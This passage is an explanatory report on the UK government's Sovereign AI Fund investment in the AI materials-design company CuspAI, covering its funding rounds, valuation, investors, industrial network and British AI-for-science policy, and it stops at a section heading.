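# The UK government's investment in CuspAI and British industrial policy for AI in science

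## CuspAI and the July 2026 funding round

CuspAI is a British company that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to design new materials. Chad Edwards, a chemist, and Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2024, with headquarters in Cambridge. On 20 July 2026 it announced that it had raised $450 million. Most of the investors were private funds, and the two that led the round were American. The UK government also bought shares through its Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund for British AI companies that it had launched in April 2026.

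The UK government's equity stake makes it a part-owner of CuspAI, so it gains when the company becomes more valuable and loses when it becomes less valuable. A research grant would not have given it this financial interest. Buying the stake was industrial policy, which is government action meant to make chosen industries grow in the country. The industry here is AI for science, the use of AI to make discoveries in fields such as materials, chemistry, biology and physics. Disputes about the purchase are mostly about whether the public money changes what CuspAI does, whether AI really finds useful materials, and whether the public can check the decision. Much depends on what kind of company CuspAI is and what happened in the round, and some of that is not public.

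### The company and its product

The Sovereign AI Fund's announcement of the deal includes biographies of both founders (Sovereign AI, 2026). Edwards comes from South Wales and was the commercial leader at Cambridge Quantum, which grew from 14 employees to more than 550 before it merged with Honeywell's quantum business to form Quantinuum. Welling is a professor at the University of Amsterdam and a former vice-president at Microsoft Research. He co-invented the variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to compress examples into a few numbers and can then turn new numbers into new examples. This work is fairly directly relevant to CuspAI, which needs software that can propose molecules and crystals nobody has made.

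CuspAI and its backers call the product a search engine for materials. A customer describes the properties it needs, such as strength, conductivity or resistance to heat. The software searches a database of known materials, generates new candidates, and simulates how each candidate would perform and whether it could be manufactured. A laboratory then makes and tests the most promising ones. The comparison with a search engine is loose, because much of what CuspAI offers its customers does not exist yet. Josh Coyne, of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, thinks the hard part is checking whether a material can be manufactured, and complains in *CuspAI* (2026) that earlier AI systems proposed materials that no laboratory could make.

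*AI material discovery startup CuspAI reportedly raising $400M round* (Deutscher, 2026) illustrates the demand for new materials with a chipmaker that may need a conductor for the tiny wiring inside a chip that withstands heat better than anything on the market. Finding one can take years. The article names CuspAI's early customers as Meta, the carmaker Hyundai and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Another early customer, the Finnish chemicals company Kemira, hired CuspAI to look for substances that remove PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", from water. The work has so far produced candidates for further testing but no product on sale.

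Most of CuspAI's business is commissioned work. Edwards told Fortune in September 2025 that the company also meant to develop its own materials, but had started with partners who had clear problems and a route to market (Kahn, 2025, *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million in new venture capital*). Its first target was carbon capture. It helped create OpenDAC with Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology, a dataset of more than 100 million data points on materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air.

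The company had about 30 employees at that time. It has since expanded beyond Cambridge, and CuspAI's *Join the materials discovery revolution* lists operations in London, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo, Singapore and the United States. Some of its staff come directly from British universities. Its chief scientific officer, Aron Walsh, is a materials scientist at Imperial College London, and Imperial College London's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI* names two research staff, a doctoral student and an undergraduate from Imperial who have also joined the company.

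CuspAI's advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the founders of modern AI; Martin van den Brink, ASML's former chief technology officer; and Lord Browne, a former head of BP. When Browne joined in September 2025, Business Weekly's *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng* described him as co-chair of the UK government's Council for Science and Technology, which advises ministers. Hinton and LeCun sit on an advisory board, although Coulter (2026), in *CuspAI lands $450m round to accelerate AI materials discovery*, places them on the company's "board". Advisers lend their names and opinions but don't have directors' legal responsibility for running the company. A listing at Companies House, the UK's company register, shows four directors, the two founders and two venture investors, who took office between March and June 2024. The membership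 may well have changed since.

### From seed round to signed term sheets

A young company that spends heavily on research before it earns much usually raises money by selling new shares. It sells them in funding rounds, conventionally named seed, Series A, Series B and so on, which tend to get larger as the company grows. In each round, the investors and the company agree on a price for the whole company, called its valuation, which sets the price of each share.

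CuspAI announced a $30 million seed round in June 2024. Edwards says it was then the largest seed round for any startup applying AI to materials. By September 2025, two American rivals, Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, had each raised $200 million in seed funding, and Kahn suspects that this competition helped push CuspAI to raise more. On 10 September 2025, CuspAI announced a $100 million Series A. The American venture firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Temasek, the Singaporean state's investment company, led the round. Hyundai and the venture arms of Nvidia and Samsung also invested. The $520 million valuation usually given for this round comes from one unnamed person who knew the deal, and CuspAI declined to confirm it. Later reports repeat the number without that caveat.

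Nine months later the Financial Times reported that CuspAI was raising about $400 million more at a valuation of $2.6 billion. Investors had signed term sheets, which set out the price and main conditions of a deal before lawyers draft the full contracts, but the deal had not closed. *CuspAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bezos Expeditions, the family office of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, was leading the round with Kleiner Perkins.

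When the company confirmed the Series B on 20 July, the sum had risen to $450 million. Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round* names Kleiner Perkins and NEA as leads and lists Bezos Expeditions among the other new investors. These roles differ from those in the June reports, so either the reports were wrong or the roles changed before closing. The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price and terms, and the others accept them. The valuation was still $2.6 billion, so private investors had apparently agreed the price at least a month before anyone announced that the UK government was taking part. It is not known whether the Sovereign AI Fund was already among the June signatories.

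### What the $2.6 billion means

When a company issues new shares, it dilutes its existing shareholders, meaning each owns a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose a founder owns 50 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 25 new ones to an investor. The founder now owns 50 of 125 shares, so the founder's stake has fallen from 50% to 40%. The founder is not necessarily poorer, because the company now has the investor's cash and each share may be worth more than before.

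How much dilution a round causes depends on whether its valuation is "post-money", which includes the new cash, or "pre-money", which leaves it out. For CuspAI's Series B this is not clear. Even the notice from the lead investors' own lawyers, Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI's US$450 Million Series B* (2026), just puts the company's value at $2.6 billion. If all of the $450 million went on new shares, the two readings come out like this:

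| | If $2.6bn is post-money | If $2.6bn is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new cash | $2.15bn | $2.6bn |
| Value with the new cash | $2.6bn | $3.05bn |
| Part of the company sold in the round | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| What an earlier 10% holding becomes | 8.3% | 8.5% |

Whether the $2.6 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money makes only a modest difference to any one shareholder, but it affects the claim that CuspAI's value jumped fivefold in under a year. The company database Sacra's *CuspAI* treats the earlier $520 million valuation as post-money. If the $2.6 billion is also post-money, it includes the $450 million that investors had just paid in, and the value of the earlier owners' holdings rose from $520 million to $2.15 billion, or about 4.1 times. That is still a very steep rise for a company of this age. The valuation is based on what a group of investors was willing to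 pay for a minority of the shares, and nobody has tested it by selling the whole company.

CuspAI's reported fundraising total does not match its announced rounds either. The three rounds come to $580 million, but the company's website gives "over $650M", and Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* gives more than $670 million. The announced rounds therefore leave $70 million to $90 million or more unaccounted for. Neither total comes with a breakdown, and there is no public explanation for the difference. Business Weekly headlined the Series A as "$100m+", and later investors may have added to that round after the announcement, but they would have had to nearly double it. Sacra's total for the years before the Series B is $130 million, which is exactly the seed round plus the Series A, so it includes no additional funding. CuspAI may have raised money between the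 rounds without announcing it, or it may be counting something other than share sales.

### Who invested

The lawyers' notice has the fullest list of investors in the Series B. By role, they were:

- Leading the round: Kleiner Perkins, a new investor, and NEA, which had also co-led the Series A.
- Joining for the first time: Bezos Expeditions, Glade Brook Capital Partners, Lux Capital, AMD Ventures (the investment arm of the chip designer AMD), Tru Arrow Partners, StepStone, the UK's Sovereign AI Fund, and Invest-NL, which invests on behalf of the Dutch state.
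- Returning: Temasek, Basis Set Ventures, Giant Ventures, Touring Capital, Prosus, Phoenix Court and Northzone.

Coulter also names the American venture capitalist John Doerr among the new investors. Nobody has published how much each investor put in, though Tech.eu reports that Bezos Expeditions took a "significant" part.

Three of these investors, the Sovereign AI Fund, Invest-NL and Temasek, manage public money, so Britain is one of at least three states with an interest in CuspAI. Singapore was the first of the three to invest, through Temasek, which co-led the Series A. The Dutch interest is unsurprising, since Welling has a post in Amsterdam and the company has an office there. People disagree about how foreign ownership on this scale affects the idea of a "sovereign" AI company.

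Several shareholders also do business with CuspAI. Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai bought shares in the Series A, and AMD bought shares in the Series B. All four belong to the industrial network that CuspAI announced on the same day as the round.

### The AI Materials Foundry

The AI Materials Foundry is a network of manufacturers, laboratories and data owners built around CuspAI's software. In its launch release, published by North American Clean Energy as *CuspAI Launches 'AI Materials Foundry' a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, CuspAI presents the network as a response to a practical shortage. Few organisations have everything needed to design materials by computer: good data, a great deal of computing power, laboratories that can make the proposed materials, and people who understand the results.

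A project in the Foundry starts when a partner specifies a material, such as a polymer below a certain cost or a catalyst with a certain reaction profile. CuspAI's platform, MIRA, generates candidates, predicts their properties and picks the best. It then plans how to make them with the equipment at one of the network's laboratories and sends the work there, taking account of location and spare capacity. The test results go back into the model. Nvidia supplies computing infrastructure. Meta's research laboratory contributes the Universal Model for Atoms, which simulates how atoms interact.

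Meta publishes its materials models openly, and CuspAI has done the same with kUPS, the simulation toolkit on which the Foundry runs. Rivals can use both, but they cannot easily copy CuspAI's data. CuspAI reports that it holds exclusive rights to train AI on the Cambridge Structural Database and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, two standard records of known crystal structures. The release does not define "exclusive", so it is unclear whom the arrangement shuts out. CuspAI has also licensed material from the scientific publisher Wiley.

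It is also unclear how much the members will share with one another. Dina (2026), in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, describes them as pooling data, laboratories and computing power. Under the narrower arrangement in the release, each partner's data stays in a private version of the platform. Yet CuspAI also expects every validated result from the Foundry to add to its own data advantage. The contracts may separate the private data from these results, but this isn't clear from the release.

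Counts of the members vary slightly. CuspAI and most press reports put the number at more than 45, while GMX's *Jeff Bezos and UK government invest in British startup CuspAI* gives "more than 48". The list in the release has 49 entries: 31 industrial partners, 15 laboratories and three data partners. The differences probably come from members joining late and from different ways of counting joint entries.

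There is little evidence of what Foundry membership commits companies to. The release mentions no fees, orders or minimum contributions, and one benefit for members is learning how to use MIRA in their own research departments, which makes the Foundry partly a sales channel. The partners' statements on CuspAI's website also give little sign of firm commitments. Kemira and Hyundai refer to work already under way, while Tokyo Electron, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, welcomes an "opportunity to collaborate", and the memory-chip company Kioxia expresses a hope. The list of partners is decent evidence that large manufacturers are interested in the technology, but much weaker evidence that they are paying for it.

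The UK government has no direct part in the Foundry, whose member list includes neither a government department nor the Sovereign AI Fund. Two British research bodies are members, the University of Cambridge and the Henry Royce Institute, the national institute for advanced materials. The Henry Royce Institute (2026) says it will contribute expertise, facilities and networks, but does not mention money. Cambridge is a founding partner of the institute, so the two memberships overlap somewhat. The other British members are the chemicals company Johnson Matthey, the solar-cell maker Oxford PV and the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which maintains the Cambridge Structural Database.

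Singapore has gone further than the UK. Its public research agency, A*STAR, joined as a founding member and at the same time signed a multi-year partnership with CuspAI covering semiconductors, carbon capture and advanced electronics, with aerospace materials to follow. Through A*STAR and Temasek, the Singaporean state is both a shareholder in CuspAI and a research partner. The British state is also a shareholder, but the UK's research links with CuspAI are through institutions that decided for themselves to join.

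### What the two sides disclosed about the public stake

The Sovereign AI Fund announced that it had invested in CuspAI as part of the Series B. Most of the announcement describes what the technology could do for batteries, semiconductors, water treatment and carbon capture. Josephine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, added that its job is to make sure companies like CuspAI can grow from the UK. In a statement quoted by GMX, Liz Kendall, the Science and Technology Secretary, praised CuspAI for applying AI to problems such as energy and climate change. GMX counts CuspAI as the fourth company to receive the fund's backing. This is consistent with the next deal, as the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* calls the chip designer OLIX the fifth company in which the fund has taken equity.

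The announcement does not disclose how much the government invested or what percentage of CuspAI it received. According to a note in the UK government's earlier press release on Ineffable Intelligence, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the fund, like most venture funds, does not comment on individual sums because they are commercially sensitive. The same note puts a typical investment at around £1 million to £10 million, while Tech.eu gives £5 million to £10 million. GMX converts the whole round to £330 million, so an investment at the top of the usual range would have supplied about 3% of it. It would also have covered only a little over a quarter of the $50 million by which the round grew between June and July. The fund allows exceptions, however, and its investment in CuspAI could be one.

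Reuters' report on the announcement opens by naming the UK government and Bezos as investors, but gives no figure for either. The short list of seven backers on CuspAI's website omits the Sovereign AI Fund, perhaps only because it is small compared with the others.

Some of the undisclosed terms could matter more than the price. Investors in a venture round often receive preferred shares, which are repaid before ordinary shares if the company is sold cheaply, and larger investors often get a seat on the board or the right to observe its meetings. A government might also ask for promises about where the headquarters, jobs or research will stay. Neither the fund's announcement nor Reuters' report of the company's announcement mentions any such right or promise, but investment contracts are normally private, so some may still exist.

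The fund expects the Series B to speed up work on the platform, expand research and bring the technology into industry. CuspAI told reporters that it would expand across the United States, Asia-Pacific and Europe. John Giannandrea, who formerly ran AI at Apple, is helping to set up the Foundry's American operations, and GMX reports an expansion into Singapore and larger teams in Cambridge, Amsterdam, Berlin, Tokyo and the United States. Neither CuspAI nor the fund has said how much of the $450 million the company will spend in Britain.

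## How the Sovereign AI Fund invests, and how large its stake can be

The terms on which the government bought shares in CuspAI are private. Based on what the Sovereign AI Fund has published about its usual investments, the stake is probably no more than about 1% of the company, and could be far less. A minister has also partly described to Parliament how the fund makes decisions.

### From the action plan to the fund

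The fund is part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025 to expand the development and use of AI in Britain. In November 2025, a week before that year's Budget, BusinessCloud reported that James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton, would chair the fund, which would have almost £500 million. By March 2026, the government had promised to launch it in April as part of a package for AI and quantum computing, in the announcement *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*.

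The fund launched on 16 April 2026, according to 150sec. Boardwave (2026), a network for European technology founders, says the launch was at the London office of Wayve, a British self-driving car company. Wise attended with Liz Kendall, then the Science and Technology Secretary, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The next day, Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026) reported that some venture capitalists expected the fund to be slow and bureaucratic. The fund wanted to look fast and unbureaucratic. It announced its first investment at the launch, and EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) quotes it describing itself as a venture fund with "the muscle of the state" behind it.

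The fund has grown since then, but official sources differ on how much. On 24 October 2026, four days before the autumn Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, gave the same figure on Budget day, which would bring the total to £560 million. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), a press release about a defence company, put the Budget increase at £140 million, for a total of £640 million. The source of the extra £80 million is unclear, but the larger figure may include money for grants or contracts as well as shares. £640 million is the more recent official total, so it is probably the better one to use, though the fund's own website still gives £500 million.

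### How the fund chooses a company

Sovereign AI's website lists five priority sectors: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and the safety and testing of AI. The description of scientific discovery mentions materials design, so CuspAI fits easily. The October Budget added a sixth sector, Physical and Industrial AI.

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) explains that the fund looks for fields where Britain already has strengths and where government backing could be decisive in producing a global winner. The fund does not aim to make Britain self-sufficient in every part of AI. Wise added a commercial test at the launch, saying that companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success", according to Tech.eu.

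These principles are broad and leave a lot to judgement. The fund is more specific about who can use the public supercomputers. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for applications: relevance to UK capability, a route to growth, technical quality, and a real need for computing power. The list applies only to computing time, though the people choosing equity investments probably consider the first three criteria too. Companies that receive either kind of support go through due diligence, meaning checks on their finances, legal position and technology, and the fund expects them to obey the law, including UK copyright law.

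The fund invests alongside private investors on "market terms", which should mean that it pays roughly the same price and accepts similar conditions. Unlike a subsidised loan, its investment does not offer cheap money. Investing this way also gives the fund some protection against overpaying, since private investors are risking their own money at the same price. The fund probably accepted CuspAI's valuation on this basis.

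### Who approves an investment

A member of Parliament asked in May 2026 who approves the fund's investments, and in particular what part ministers, the department and the fund's chair would play. Narayan's written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) reproduces, describes three bodies:

- An independent Investment Committee takes "the vast majority" of decisions on individual companies.
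- The board of British Technology Investments (BTI), the government-owned company that makes the fund's share purchases, may decide exceptional cases. The committee's authority comes from this board, which also reviews the fund's performance.
- The Sovereign AI Strategy Board oversees the programme as a whole.

The answer gives ministers and the chair no role in approving individual investments, but it doesn't expressly rule one out. Nor does it define an exceptional case. An unusually large purchase would probably count as one, so if the fund paid much more than its normal maximum for CuspAI, the decision may have gone to the BTI board. Neither the fund nor the government has said which body approved the deal.

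A committee makes most of the fund's decisions, partly so that the fund can move quickly. A funding round can close within weeks, and the fund would miss some rounds if a minister had to approve every investment. Using a committee also makes it harder for ministers to steer money towards a favoured company, though they still influence the fund through the budget and objectives the government sets. Narayan told Parliament that the government would judge the fund by whether it helps important AI companies grow and stay in the UK, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry, alongside the usual controls on public money.

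### British Technology Investments

BTI is much older than the fund. Companies House's *British Technology Investments Limited* records that it was incorporated on 12 September 2019, with an office in Whitehall, as a private company limited by guarantee. A company of this type has no shares, and its members promise to contribute a set sum, usually a token one, if it fails. It is therefore slightly more exact to call BTI "government-controlled" than "government-owned".

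Until 2026, British Technology Investments Ltd (BTI) invested for the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), which backs "dual-use" (civilian and military) technology. The government's directory entry, *British Technology Investments Ltd*, still described only that work in March 2026, a month before the Sovereign AI Fund's launch. Reusing BTI meant the government could buy shares without first setting up a new company with its own directors, accounts and rules.

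In early 2025, Companies House listed four officers of BTI, including a director whose occupation was given as civil servant. The board's membership may have changed when BTI took on the new fund. If it hasn't, officials have at least some say over the exceptional cases. Narayan called only the Investment Committee independent.

### Who controls the fund since July 2026

CuspAI announced its funding round on 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham became prime minister. Burnham soon dismissed Kendall, who had welcomed the investment, and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run the fund.

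Most of DSIT's AI work went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the move on 21 July. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* adds that the Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, and that Narayan became Minister for AI. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) names Louise Haigh as head of the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds as head of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which took over other parts of DSIT. Other responsibilities, including digital skills and online harms, went to the culture department, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

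It is harder to tell which department now oversees the fund itself. The best evidence is the press releases about its later investments. The Cabinet Office announced the OLIX deal on 3 August jointly with the business department and Narayan, and has been the lead publisher of the fund's announcements since. The fund therefore most likely answers to Narayan in the Cabinet Office, while the business department still has some interest in it. Which department now oversees BTI is less certain. The change in oversight may matter little for individual deals if the Investment Committee still makes the decisions, but it affects who sets the fund's priorities and who answers to Parliament for its results.

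Two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had tried to stop the reorganisation. In a letter quoted in Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*, they warned Burnham that breaking up DSIT would slow its work, including its work on the fund. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake, arguing that three departments with wider responsibilities would find it harder to coordinate.

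So far the fund's announcements don't show much of a slowdown. It announced the OLIX deal two weeks after the change of prime minister, although the deal must have been well advanced by then. It then announced nothing for about ten weeks, which could be because of the reorganisation or the summer. Between mid-October and late November it announced four investments, its busiest period so far.

### Support besides cash

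The fund appeals to founders mainly because it can offer things a private investor cannot, of which computing time is probably the most valuable. A company can receive up to 1 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the national group of public AI supercomputers. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Demand has far exceeded what the fund expected to supply. By June 2026 it had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, and it responded by doubling the amount available to startups, as Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) announced. The application round has since closed.

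The fund also helps companies recruit abroad by paying for up to ten visas for research staff, with a decision promised within one working day. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the cost at £3,000 to £14,000 per person, or £30,000 to £140,000 for all ten. That is a trivial sum for a company that has just raised $450 million, and the speed is worth more to it than the money. Companies can also contact the Home Office directly when an application gets stuck. Recruits still have to qualify under an ordinary route, such as the Skilled Worker visa, because there is no special AI visa.

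The fund offers grants for what it calls strategic assets, currently datasets for AI and automated laboratories. These are meant to be useful to several companies, and universities can take part. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, written for American exporters, puts each first-round grant at $1.3 million to $12 million, or about £1 million to £9 million. It also mentions a larger programme of up to $215 million planned for later in 2026, if the government approves it. According to *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, an application has to score at least four out of five on every criterion at the second stage. The Investment Committee, which also decides on shares, then scores the application's strategic fit and makes the final choice.

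Government departments may also become customers, through a separate procurement scheme. The fund can pay the legal fees of turning an overseas startup into a UK company, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* by the law firm Travers Smith.

Travers Smith also notes that the fund does not require companies to stay in Britain and relies instead on making Britain attractive. The firm thinks this is probably right, because compulsion "rarely produces the best companies", but it means the incentives have to compete with what founders can get elsewhere.

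It isn't clear how much of this CuspAI has used. The visa scheme is open to portfolio companies once the fund has bought its shares, so CuspAI should qualify. But Sovereign AI mentioned no computing time, grant or government contract when it announced the deal, though it has publicized such extras in other cases. When it invested in the security company Augur in October, it announced access to a supercomputer at the same time.

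### The right of first refusal

In return for its help, the fund sometimes asks for a right of first refusal on a company's next funding round. This right normally lets the holder buy shares before another investor can, on the terms the company has agreed with that investor. The holder can decline without penalty.

Suppose the fund gives a startup computing time in 2026 and buys no shares. A year later the startup has done well, and a private investor offers to put in £20 million at a valuation of £100 million. With a right of first refusal, the fund could make some of that investment itself at the same price, up to the limit in the contract. This would give the fund a place in a round that might otherwise have been full, at a price the private investor had already worked out. But investors may be less willing to do that work if someone else can then take part of the deal.

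At the launch in April, six startups received supercomputer access without an equity investment: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Computer Weekly reports that the fund agreed rights of first refusal with some of the companies given computing time, but does not name them. Boardwave says that an equity investment may also include such a right. In CuspAI's case, it could help the government avoid dilution by buying more shares in a later round. Whether the CuspAI contract includes one is not public.

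### The portfolio

The fund announced at least nine equity investments between April and November 2026. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) dates the first, in Callosum, to 16 April, and Sovereign AI (2026) dates the investment in Ineffable Intelligence to later that month. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) shows that Isomorphic Labs had been added by 20 May. CuspAI and OLIX followed in the summer. In August, Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* page listed five companies, which matches this count of five.

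The first of the autumn deals was with Augur, according to Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026). The next two were with Potential Sciences, covered in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026), and Fractile, covered in its *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The last was with the defence company Agon, covered in the press release that gave the higher figure for the Budget increase.

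| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it does | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Callosum | Software that runs AI across different types of chip | Round of about €86m |
| April | Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns without relying on human data | British Business Bank also invested |
| By 20 May | Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Series B of about €1.8bn |
| 20 July | CuspAI | Materials design | Series B of $450m |
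| 3 August | OLIX | AI chips | First deal after DSIT's break-up |
| 14 October | Augur | Software to protect public places and infrastructure | Also received supercomputer access |
| 5 November | Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry and medicines | Also received computing time |
| 11 November | Fractile | AI chips | Series C of over £500m, valuing it at over £5bn |
| 23 November | Agon | Training and testing of defence AI | Series A of $70m, valuing it at $450m |

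The round sizes for Callosum and Isomorphic Labs come from Tech.eu's funding database. All the sums in the table are for whole rounds, not the fund's share.

Two of the fund's partners are also public bodies. One is the British Business Bank, the government's development bank, which invested in Ineffable Intelligence and Fractile. It usually invests in private venture funds, which choose the companies, so these direct investments are somewhat unusual for it. The other is NSSIF, which first invested alongside the Sovereign AI Fund in the Agon round. Both funds normally invest through BTI, a government-controlled company, so BTI may well hold both stakes.

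### An early-stage fund in a late round

Sovereign AI describes its capital on its website as "early-stage equity investment of up to £10M". It explains in its strategy article that early backing can have an outsized effect on a startup's future. A company with five employees and no other investor may not survive without £2 million, while one that already has hundreds of millions of pounds on offer is much less likely to depend on that sum.

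CuspAI was clearly in the second group by its Series B. Wise told the launch audience that the fund would introduce its companies to the best investors in the world when they came to raise larger rounds, but CuspAI had found several of those investors before the fund's involvement was announced.

The CuspAI investment was still within the fund's rules. The same website gives the fund's range as "Pre-Seed to Growth", and the UK government's press release on Ineffable Intelligence says that it will invest in companies "at the early and growth-stage". The strategy article says only that the fund *usually* invests early. The rounds for Isomorphic Labs and Fractile were both larger than CuspAI's. At least three of the fund's nine investments were therefore in rounds of more than £300 million, so "early-stage" no longer describes its investments very well.

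The fund's share of a round depends heavily on the round's size. At the exchange rates implied by press reports of the CuspAI deal, £10 million would have been about 14% of Callosum's round, 3% of CuspAI's, under 2% of Fractile's and less than 1% of Isomorphic Labs'.

### How large the CuspAI stake could be

The estimate below depends first on how much the fund is allowed to invest. Its typical range is £1 million to £10 million. At the launch, 150sec found a maximum of £20 million on the official website, and Boardwave described £20 million as a cap. The website now shows £10 million in its visible text, but the summary it supplies to search engines still has "£1M-£20M". Either the fund lowered its limit in the spring, or £10 million is the normal maximum and £20 million the absolute one, so it is worth testing the estimate with both limits.

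An investor's stake is the amount invested divided by the value of the company including the new cash. GMX's conversion of the $450 million round to £330 million implies an exchange rate of about $1.36 to the pound. At that rate, CuspAI's $2.6 billion valuation is about £1.9 billion. If that valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the new cash, £10 million buys about 0.5% of the company. If it is pre-money, CuspAI is worth about £2.2 billion after the round, and £10 million buys a little less.

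Later rounds will reduce the percentage further unless the fund buys more shares. The last column of the table assumes that CuspAI raises money twice more and sells 15% of itself each time, close to what it sold in the Series B.

| Amount invested | Part of the round | Stake if $2.6bn is post-money | Stake if $2.6bn is pre-money | Post-money stake after two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
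| £10m | 3% | 0.52% | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| £20m | 6% | 1.05% | 0.89% | 0.76% |

Even if the fund paid more than £20 million, it could not easily have bought a large stake. Buying 5% of CuspAI would have cost about £95 million, nearly a fifth of the fund's original £500 million.

A small stake also limits what the public can earn. Venture funds expect many of their investments to fail and rely on a few very successful ones to pay for the rest. Travers Smith describes the government's approach the same way, with "a few stars" repaying the risk taken across many companies. A £10 million stake in CuspAI would have to grow fiftyfold to repay £500 million on its own. CuspAI would then need to be worth about £95 billion ($130 billion) before dilution, or about £132 billion with the dilution in the table.

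The same money buys a much larger share of a younger company. If the fund put £10 million into a startup worth £50 million after the investment, it would own 20%. Before dilution, that stake would be worth £500 million if the company reached £2.5 billion, which is slightly less than a third above CuspAI's valuation. Most startups worth £50 million never get near that, and CuspAI is probably less likely to fail than the average one, so a late investment can be a sensible way to lower the fund's risk. If CuspAI became ten times more valuable, the government would make a profit of £90 million on £10 million, less the effect of dilution. But CuspAI is unlikely to make enough to pay for all the fund's other investments.

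Filings at Companies House could eventually replace these estimates. A UK company must report the number and price of any shares it issues, and its yearly confirmation statement must include its shareholders. If BTI holds its shares directly in CuspAI's UK company, dividing its holding by the total number of shares would give the government's percentage.

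## Other public support for AI in science, 2025 to 2026

The UK government published its *AI for Science Strategy* on 20 November 2025, eight months before it bought shares in CuspAI. The strategy lists CuspAI with Latent Labs, DaltonTx and Orbital as homegrown startups that could bring Britain influence and economic growth. Ministers also promised that the Sovereign AI Fund, which launched five months later, would give priority to AI for science when it helped companies to expand in the UK. Buying shares is therefore part of the strategy, but a fairly small part, because most of it is about giving researchers data, computing time and training.

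### The AI for Science Strategy

Materials science is one of the strategy's five priority fields, along with engineering biology, fusion energy, medical research and quantum technologies. The government chose fields where Britain is already strong and AI could bring progress, and that fit its wider industrial strategy. The strategy doesn't rank the fields.

In practice, the government has put medicine first. The strategy relies heavily on "missions", scientific targets with deadlines, and the only one it launched is about drugs. By 2030, the government wants researchers to be able to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days. The mission statement does not define when the 100 days begin, which will make success hard to judge. The government promised a handful of further missions in 2026, but did not commit to one on materials.

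The other targets apply to every field. The government wants at least 1,000 doctoral researchers to start training in both AI and a science over five years. It also wants UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, to store and catalogue all useful data from experiments at its facilities by 2030.

The strategy comes with up to £137 million of the £2 billion that the government is investing in its AI plans between 2026 and 2030. UKRI will deliver this funding, starting with drug discovery. The public supercomputers and the Sovereign AI Fund have separate budgets. £137 million is small by the standards of private companies in this field. CuspAI's Series B alone raised about £330 million, 2.4 times as much. This may be why the government prefers to spend the money on resources that many researchers can share.

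The government has separately committed an initial £50 million to a National Materials Innovation Programme, partly for software that helps to discover and test materials. Britain also has a strong public laboratory in this area, the University of Liverpool's £81 million Materials Innovation Factory, founded with Unilever. A mobile robot there carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention.

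The UK government is expanding a project with the Henry Royce Institute to collect materials data in a form that AI systems can use, because it thinks data is what materials science lacks most. It argues that the field has no equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, the open archive on which AlphaFold was trained. Scientists have been adding to that archive since 1971, and by 2020 it held 172,816 structures determined by experiment.

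CuspAI has taken nearly the opposite approach and reportedly holds exclusive rights to two crystal databases. A good public dataset would help those rivals at least as much as it helped CuspAI, so two of the government's tools partly work against each other here. Under the strategy, the government also plans to seek agreements with companies that would let researchers use private records of failed experiments, for example in materials. CuspAI's network of laboratories should produce plenty of these records. As a shareholder, the government might be well placed to ask for them, but neither CuspAI nor the fund has mentioned such an agreement.

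### Computing time

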